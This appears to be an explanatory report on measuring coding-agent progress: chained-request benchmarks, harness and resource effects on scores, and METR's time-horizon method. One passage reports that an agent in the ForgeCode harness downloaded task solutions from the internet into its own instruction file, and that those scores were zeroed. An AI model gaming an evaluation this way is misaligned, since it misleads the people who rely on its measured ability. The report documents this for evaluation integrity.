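In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran such a comparison with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never learns the result, and the chain continues even if the code fails. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests.

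Ten models completed an average of 51% of chains, compared with about 95% of requests taken one at a time. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of inherited code, because even a small chance of failure on each request adds up over a chain. A model with a 95% chance of success on each request would get through 20 requests without a failure only 36% of the time, and the ten models did so 39% of the time. The 51% figure is higher because it includes chains in which the agent later repaired its mistakes. The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because it comes only from points in the chains where a model had, with retries, got every earlier request right.

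Cuadron and Gupta gave each model the same next request on two versions of the project, one written by the human developers and one by the model itself, at points where both versions had passed all the tests so far. Across the eleven models compared, success rates on the two versions differed by one point on average and by 3.6 points at most. An agent's own code was almost as good a starting point as human code, as long as it was correct.

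The table shows how often three models failed a request that came straight after a failure nobody had pointed out. It excludes failures carried over from before.

| Model | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed failure | Those same later requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

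In the first two columns, a failure is three to seven times as likely after an unnoticed failure. But failures tend to come in difficult stretches of a project, where the next request is harder too. The last column adjusts for this using runs of the same requests on correct human code. The remaining difference is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The 9-point difference could be chance, but the other two are clear evidence that building on an undetected mistake makes another failure more likely.

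Agents rarely catch these mistakes because they rely on tests they wrote themselves. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that already worked. For example, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (a Python feature that wraps one function in another) so that programmers could combine them. Because the project's history showed that the decorators were new, GPT-5.6 treated them as having no older behaviour to preserve and redesigned them. The redesign broke two hidden tests from an earlier request, in which GPT-5.6 had written the decorators itself.

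Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents each time their code failed verification and gave them one chance to fix it, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the agents did about as well on the next request as they did on code that had never been wrong.

The hidden tests may have caused some of the failures. Language models reviewed 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of them, or 17%, to tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them. The instructions name the functions and classes that the tests will call, which gives the agent part of the human developers' design. The finding that an agent's own correct code is a good foundation may therefore not hold for problems like those in SlopCodeBench, where the agent has to work out the whole design itself.

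### Splitting one task into steps

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found no comparable loss when they delivered a task in steps. They first studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in JetBrains programming tools. Half the sessions had one user message, and a third had at least three. The engineers often moved between fixing bugs, asking how the code worked, planning and reviewing.

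To make a benchmark more like the longer sessions, Slinko and colleagues had a language model split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages. In this pilot of their method, SWE-TaskFlow, the agent received the messages one at a time in the same conversation and kept its code between them. The final tests stayed the same. Four models each attempted the tasks three times in both the original and split formats.

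Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the average cost. The success rate rose for some models and fell for others, and most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With three runs and no significance tests, Slinko and colleagues could have missed a small effect, but a drop as large as the gaps in EvoCode-Bench would have been obvious.

The result differs mainly because splitting a task does not add work. The three messages describe the same change as the original issue, whereas a chain in BOBA-Bench requires 20 changes, each of which can fail. The pilot also runs its final tests only after the third message, so an agent can correct an early mistake without losing credit. In EvoCode-Bench, the same mistake would end the attempt.

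In the pilot, the agent's own design choices also have little chance to cause problems later. Most of the code is still human-written, and the three messages describe one feature or repair whose requirements were fixed in advance. The model that split the issues had to keep every requirement and add none, so a later message should not overturn an earlier one. In EvoCode-Bench, by contrast, 110 of the 227 rounds correct or contradict something the agent had already built.

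Keeping the conversation probably matters less. In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta compared continuing a conversation with starting a new one on the same faulty code. For the three models they tested, the failure rate on the next request differed by about four percentage points or less.

The pilot is therefore consistent with BOBA-Bench. It shows that receiving one task in instalments does little harm to an agent's success rate, and BOBA-Bench shows that an agent can build well on its own correct code. Agents struggle with long series of requests and with mistakes that stay in the code.

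### Do newer models narrow the gap?

The next table compares successive models on single and repeated requests. For EvoCode-Bench, it shows SR for single requests and MT@4 for repeated requests. For BOBA-Bench, it shows success on human code for single requests and the percentage of completed chains for repeated requests.

| Benchmark | Change of model | Single request | Repeated requests | Gap in points |
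|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCode-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 78.9% to 76.7% | 44.0% to 54.0% | 34.9 to 22.7 |
| EvoCode-Bench | Qwen3.5-397B to Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.1% to 57.3% | 4.6% to 29.4% | 39.5 to 27.9 |
| BOBA-Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 94.6% to 94.8% | 39.2% to 61.6% | 55.4 to 33.2 |
| BOBA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | 94.8% to 96.5% | 61.6% to 66.7% | 33.2 to 29.8 |
| BOBA-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.7% to 93.4% | 45.2% to 50.3% | 48.5 to 43.1 |

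The gap narrows in all five rows, and in three of them the single-request score falls or changes by less than half a point. The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Opus 4.7 ran with high reasoning effort and Opus 4.6 with its default setting, which may explain part of the difference between them. The two Qwen models may differ in size as well as generation. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol is small enough to be due to chance.

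The results on SlopCodeBench are less uniform. It has no single-request score on correct code, but it shows whether newer models keep a growing program working. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, the strict score rose from 9.7% to 14.8%, and erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, the isolated score rose from 17.3% to 20.9%, but the strict score fell from 9.2% to 8.2%, a difference of two checkpoints. Erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The newer Opus model was better at adding features but no better at keeping the whole program correct. The SWE-TaskFlow pilot found no stable gap that a newer model could narrow.

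In BOBA-Bench, the odds of completing a chain rose by a factor of 2.5 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the single-request score hardly changed. Some of that contrast comes from which requests are counted, because each model's single-request score covers only the points where its own earlier code was correct. Within the chains, success on requests with no earlier failure still in the code rose from 90.7% for Opus 4.8 to 95.8% for Opus 5 and 96.5% for Opus 5.5. A gain of about five points per request compounds into a much larger gain over 20 requests.

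The newer models were still more likely to fail a request when an earlier failure remained in their code. With one earlier request still failing, the failure rate on the next request rose from 9.3% to 15.8% for Opus 4.8, from 4.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5, and from 3.5% to 6.4% for Opus 5.5. These are increases by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The figures don't adjust for the possibility that requests after a failure were harder, but they suggest that the newer models completed more chains mainly because they made fewer mistakes, not because each mistake affected later requests less.

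Opus 5 and 5.5 had also memorized more of the projects' code than Opus 4.8. Given the first 40% of a section of a human-written change, Opus 4.8 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 4.9% of cases, Opus 5 in 14.1% and Opus 5.5 in 19.2%. Cuadron and Gupta found no measurable advantage on the projects each model had memorized, but the samples were too small to rule one out.

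## How much of a gain belongs to the model, and how much to the software around it?

When a company announces a higher score for a new model, the harness, the reasoning effort or the computers that ran the test may have changed too. In controlled comparisons, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. But successive models are often only a few points apart, and a different harness or time limit can move a score by more than that. Some harnesses also suit one model better than another, so the size of the gain between two generations can depend on which harness is used.

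### What the harness controls

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. At every step, a harness sends the model instructions and a description of the available tools. These take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. The only tool in mini-SWE-agent is a command line, while the other two add tools for searching and editing files.

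The harness also manages the context, which is the text the model can see at one time. Every model has a maximum context length, and the record of a long task can exceed it. Claude Code and OpenCode then shorten the record, while mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. On 45 hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent ended 11 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B for this reason.

Harnesses also differ in when they retry and stop. If a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. On a larger set of tasks, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in OpenCode ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Other harnesses call the model several times per step. In Triframe, which METR uses, one call gives advice, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals so the harness can carry out the best one.

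Two scores listed under the same model and harness can come from runs with different reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page notes that some harnesses set or adjust reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports that runs at higher effort settings used far more tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0 without a proportional gain in score. The effect can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses, by about one or two tasks out of 45.

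Scores can depend even on how the model is accessed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gained up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified by using its newer programming interface, and that some companies hosting open models return empty or cut-off replies.

### Nine scores for Claude Opus 4.6

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and tests. The benchmark's public leaderboard accepts entries from many harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, list nine entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6.

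| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Capy | 75.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% |
| TongAgents | 71.9% |
| Droid | 69.9% |
| Crux | 66.9% |
| Mux | 66.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% |

Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2*, a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, matches seven of the nine scores. It lists ForgeCode at 81.8%, while Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* listed it at 79.8% in April.

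The range of almost 22 points is still a poor estimate of what a better harness adds, because the scores at both ends have problems. ForgeCode's agent first writes itself a file of instructions. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reported that the maintainers had changed the scores for those attempts to zero, which may explain the drop from 81.8% to 79.8%.

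At the other end, some of Claude Code's failures came from faulty tasks. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of those had allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, which is the most of any combination the maintainers tested and more than half the range in the table.

Without the highest and lowest, the other seven scores still span more than 12 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise finds that gaps between harnesses on this leaderboard are mostly larger than the reported standard errors. But the entrants chose their own harnesses and settings, so the leaderboard can't show which feature caused the gaps.

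### Memory and time limits

Two of those settings, memory and time, can change a score even when the model and harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest was the original setup, which stopped a task if it even briefly exceeded its recommended allowance, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

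Most of that gain did not come from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in the success rate was within the range of chance, because most of the attempts that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory.

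One task, for example, requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight limit favours the second approach, so it can change the gap between two generations of AI models as well as their individual scores.

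The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. When Anthropic's engineers tested 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Gorinova and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the AI company AI21, which found that the allocation of computing resources, the way the runs were organised and the random seed all affected the pass rate for a fixed model and harness.

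Time limits can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's harness, Codex, with Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own. Under the standard time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the first gap closed and the second shrank to 5 points, which indicates that Codex had mainly helped the models finish sooner.

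More than half of all failed attempts in the study ran out of time, and the share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. A new model that was faster but no more capable would therefore score higher under the standard limits. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task eight hours, a limit that leading models rarely reach.

### Changing only the harness

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that repeated runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a single run in each of two harnesses cannot separate a harness effect from chance. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in each of three harnesses on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human screeners had estimated would take longest.

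No harness led consistently. Each scored highest with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining model. Changing the harness reversed the result on 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run, while changing the model reversed it on 26%. On 445 other tasks, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although one has more than twenty times as much introductory text as the other.

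Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably in part because of the cut-off replies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was another, scoring 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 long tasks. One model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

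Two other studies divide the variation in results between models and harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed ten models and ten harnesses in overlapping combinations. It attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the particular pairing, though the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the model explained 2.7% and the harness 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. These shares are smaller because the total variation in that study also includes luck and differences between tasks, which explained 32%. The model's share was about six times the harness's in the first study and nine times in the second.

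These ratios don't transfer directly to comparisons between successive models. A sample that includes both weak and strong models makes the model's share look large. Two successive releases may differ little, and the harness then accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

Older comparisons often found larger harness effects. Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, and says weaker models are especially sensitive to the harness. Some published gaps also reflect how well a harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

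Evidence from recent products suggests that harnesses have not been improving quickly, so they probably account for little of the rise in scores over time. Claude Opus 5 did about as well on the 45 long tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found that a fixed model made no significant gain while its token use almost doubled.

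METR found a similar mix of small effects and exceptions when it moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* also changed the set of tasks, but it compares five models on the old tasks in both systems.

| Model | 50% time horizon in Vivaria | 50% time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
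| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria. METR suggests that both were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though the estimate for Sonnet 4.5 rose by a third. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly equal horizons for all three models tested. The horizons for o3 were 116 and 119 minutes.

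The switch had a modest effect on measured progress. From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grew about tenfold in Vivaria and thirteenfold in Inspect. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, it grew by a factor of 31 or 45, depending on the software. Both are very large increases, but they imply somewhat different doubling times.

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR also tested whether commercial harnesses would do better than its own. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, but the difference was not significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hardly changed its time horizon. One likely reason the commercial harnesses did no better is that companies design them for work with a person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there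 was no user.

### When the gain changes size, then sign

Entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard show how much a measured gain can depend on the pairing of a model with a harness, the software around it. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness for the Claude models, and Gemini CLI is Google's for the Gemini models.

| Model | Company's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
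| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.7 by 9.2 points in Claude Code and by 8.5 in Terminus 2, so the choice of harness barely affects the measured gain as long as both models use the same one. Using different harnesses affects it much more, with a gain of 12.8 points from Opus 4.7 in Terminus 2 to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but only 4.9 from Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2.

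Roughly 9 of the 12.8 points come from the model and 4 from the harness, whichever is changed first. Changing the model first adds 8.5 points, and then changing the harness adds 4.3. In the opposite order, the harness adds 3.6 and the model 9.2.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI but 4.1 points lower in Terminus 2. Going from Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI to Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 raises the score by 4 points, and that whole gain can be credited to either the model or the harness, depending on which change is counted first. If the model changes first, it adds 4.4 points and the harness subtracts 0.4. If the harness changes first, it adds 8.1 points and the model subtracts 4.1. Neither calculation is wrong; they differ because Terminus 2 helps the older model but not the newer one.

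The Gemini result could be partly luck. Each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the difference between two scores has a margin of about 4 points, which is as large as the changes. Liu and Han's results contain a similar reversal, also from a small sample. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed eight more of the 45 long tasks than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in mini-SWE-agent it passed an average of 1.5 fewer.

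Readers run into the same problem when they combine company announcements. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 88.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 0.8 points. But the leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Anthropic measured about 81% in mini-SWE-agent. The gain would be 10.6 points if measured from the lowest of these scores.

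### A common harness or the best one?

One remedy is to run every model in the same simple harness. Epoch AI considers this enough for comparing models, and warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) used the Terminus 2 harness for every model and measured 87.64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

A common harness may handicap a model trained to use other tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned in one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the harness Pi than in two others, while the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed. With Pi as the common harness, Inkling's next generation would look better if the company had merely trained it to use Pi.

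For the strongest models, the handicap now seems small. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 of Liu and Han's 45 long tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score in Terminus 2 was almost the same as the 87.4% that Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists for it in Codex, though different evaluators ran those tests.

The alternative is to use the best harness available for each model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much recent progress in real use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that tests in METR's own harness miss it. METR compared these products with its harness and found no such advantage on its tasks. But the agents worked alone, so the result is weak evidence of how much the products help a programmer who checks and redirects the work.

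A model's score with the best harness shows what a customer can get, but it also reflects the engineering of the harness and may reflect extra computation. For example, OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 88.8% to 91.9% in a mode that uses several agents. If only the newer generation has such a mode, comparing the best scores will overstate how much the model itself improved.

A common harness is the better default for measuring progress between model generations because it removes one cause of false gains. Running both generations in a second harness then shows whether the gain depends on how model and harness are paired, as it did for Gemini.

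### What a score report should state

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the model, the version of the harness, the computing environment and the version of the benchmark, along with at least one test in which something other than the model changes. Liu and Han add that any claimed harness effect should come with a repeat of the same setup. To make two generations comparable, a report needs to include:

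- the exact model version, its reasoning effort and the service that hosted it
- the harness and its version, any changes to its prompts or tools, and whether it used several agents or attempts
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and whether the agent had internet access
- the processor and memory allowance, including both the guaranteed amount and the point at which the system shuts the task down
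- the version of the benchmark, any tasks left out, and the number of runs

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Readers need more caution when time limits or harnesses differ more widely, as the results for GPT-5.4 show.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old scores are still usable. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the models again because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the existing work, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

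Researchers can't always rerun an older model. When METR updated its time horizons, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

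## How does task length change the apparent speed of progress?

Even when every model is tested with the same harness and settings, task length affects how fast models seem to improve. If all of a benchmark's tasks take a skilled person about the same time, scores rise quickly only while models are learning to handle tasks of that length. Almost all attempts fail before then and pass afterwards. METR avoids this problem by using tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours and reporting the length of task a model can handle rather than a percentage score. These lengths have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on which tasks are included, and the estimates for the newest models are much less certain than the upward trend.

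### Benchmarks with one task length

Suppose a model's odds of completing a task equal its 50% time horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 1:1 (50%) on a one-hour task, 4:1 (80%) on a 15-minute task and 1:4 (20%) on a four-hour task. The table applies this rule to six hypothetical generations of models, each with four times the horizon of the one before. Each column represents a benchmark whose tasks are all the same length.

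| Model's 50% time horizon | 4-minute tasks | 64-minute tasks | 17-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 64 minutes | 94.1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 4.3 hours | 98.5% | 80% | 20% |
| 17 hours | 99.6% | 94.1% | 50% |

The models improve at a constant rate, but the scores in each column follow part of the same S-shaped curve. Between the last two generations, the score rises by one point on the four-minute tasks, 14 points on the 64-minute tasks and 30 points on the 17-hour tasks. Between the first two, the gains are 30 points, four points and a third of a point, respectively. Someone who followed only one benchmark would conclude that progress had stopped if it used the four-minute tasks, or had just begun if it used the 17-hour tasks.

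Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to astronomy. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest realistic score is near 93%. The closest equivalent in coding is SWE-bench Verified, which has mostly short tasks and a top score above 92%.

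Scores on a replacement benchmark with longer tasks form a new curve and share no unit with scores on the old benchmark. Lee points out that researchers can tell that one benchmark is harder than another but not by how much, which makes it hard to compare models released several years apart.

### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's solution is to put tasks of very different lengths on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies the choice of length on the grounds that AI agents seem to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for any one step. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest include questions about programming language syntax. According to Lee, one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python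 program that tests trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours. Repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

METR measures the length of a task by timing people on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals who average about five years' experience, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have no usable measured time, and that METR uses an expert's value for them.

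Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Because p follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, only ratios of length matter. Going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The fit uses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates.

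The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate s:

H = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

A slope of 1 gives the simple rule used in the table above. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours has a predicted success rate of 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5 and the same 50% horizon, the predicted success rates on the same tasks are 67% and 33%, and the 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon although one is much more reliable on short tasks.

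METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build the exponential trend into the results. Time horizons can also cover a much wider range than percentage scores. Lee calculates that the horizon grew by a factor of 5,400, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5.

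### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with Time Horizon 1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Comparing the old and new estimates for the same models shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
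|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR changed its tasks, its time-horizon estimate fell by 57% for GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. As a result, the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 59-fold on the new tasks, compared with 16-fold on the old ones. METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to that switch. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

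The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share most of their tasks. The two trends also use different, though overlapping, sets of models.

The starting date affects the doubling time even more than the task set does. From 2019 onwards, the doubling time is 196 days on either version, although both calculations use the old estimates for models from before 2023. That is growth of about 3.6 times a year, compared with about 7 times for a doubling time of 131 days and about 17 times for 89 days. Much of the speed-up described in a LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, comes from comparing the trend since 2019 with the trend since 2024. The post took the revision as a sign that METR's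 estimate of progress had become much faster than the original 3.3 times a year, but on the old tasks the horizon had already been growing about tenfold a year since 2024.

The larger task set made the newest estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, because shorter ones no longer show where those models begin to fail.

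### The end of the task set

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to exhausting the new task set within weeks. METR puts its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR's measure saturates differently from an ordinary benchmark. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, too few failures remain to put an upper limit on its ability, and the interval widens. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

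Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, that forecast seemed much too conservative, although Cotra did not take the figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would raise the limit, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. It would also be hard to find experienced programmers who could leave their jobs for several weeks.

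### Why better results can lower the horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its statistical choices affected the horizons. The analysis followed the discovery that the fitting software had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve a little too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also made progress look faster, because it tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The doubling times that METR published in January predate the correction.

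An experiment with Opus 4.6 shows how much the shape of the curve affects the measured horizon. METR replaced the model's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. The table shows approximate success rates calculated from these horizons.

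| Task length | Curve for the real results | Curve with perfect short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A single curve has to fit both the shortest and the longest tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy for it, and the fitting method penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure is about 0.7 units if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, 3 units if it predicted 95%, and almost 7 units if it predicted 99.9%. Avoiding the largest penalties results in a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks.

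A shallower curve declines more slowly as tasks get longer. If the set had many tasks of 50 or 100 hours and Opus 4.6 failed them, those failures would pull the curve down. With no task longer than about 30 hours, there is little to pull it down, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If the model's results on the short tasks are perfect, the curve no longer needs to be shallow. A steeper curve fits the long tasks just as well and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR found that this lowered the result substantially only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the task set at the time.

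METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Most of them gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's usual curve. One alternative, a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's constant failure rate as a special case, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the usual curve. The best predictions came from giving all models the same slope, which puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

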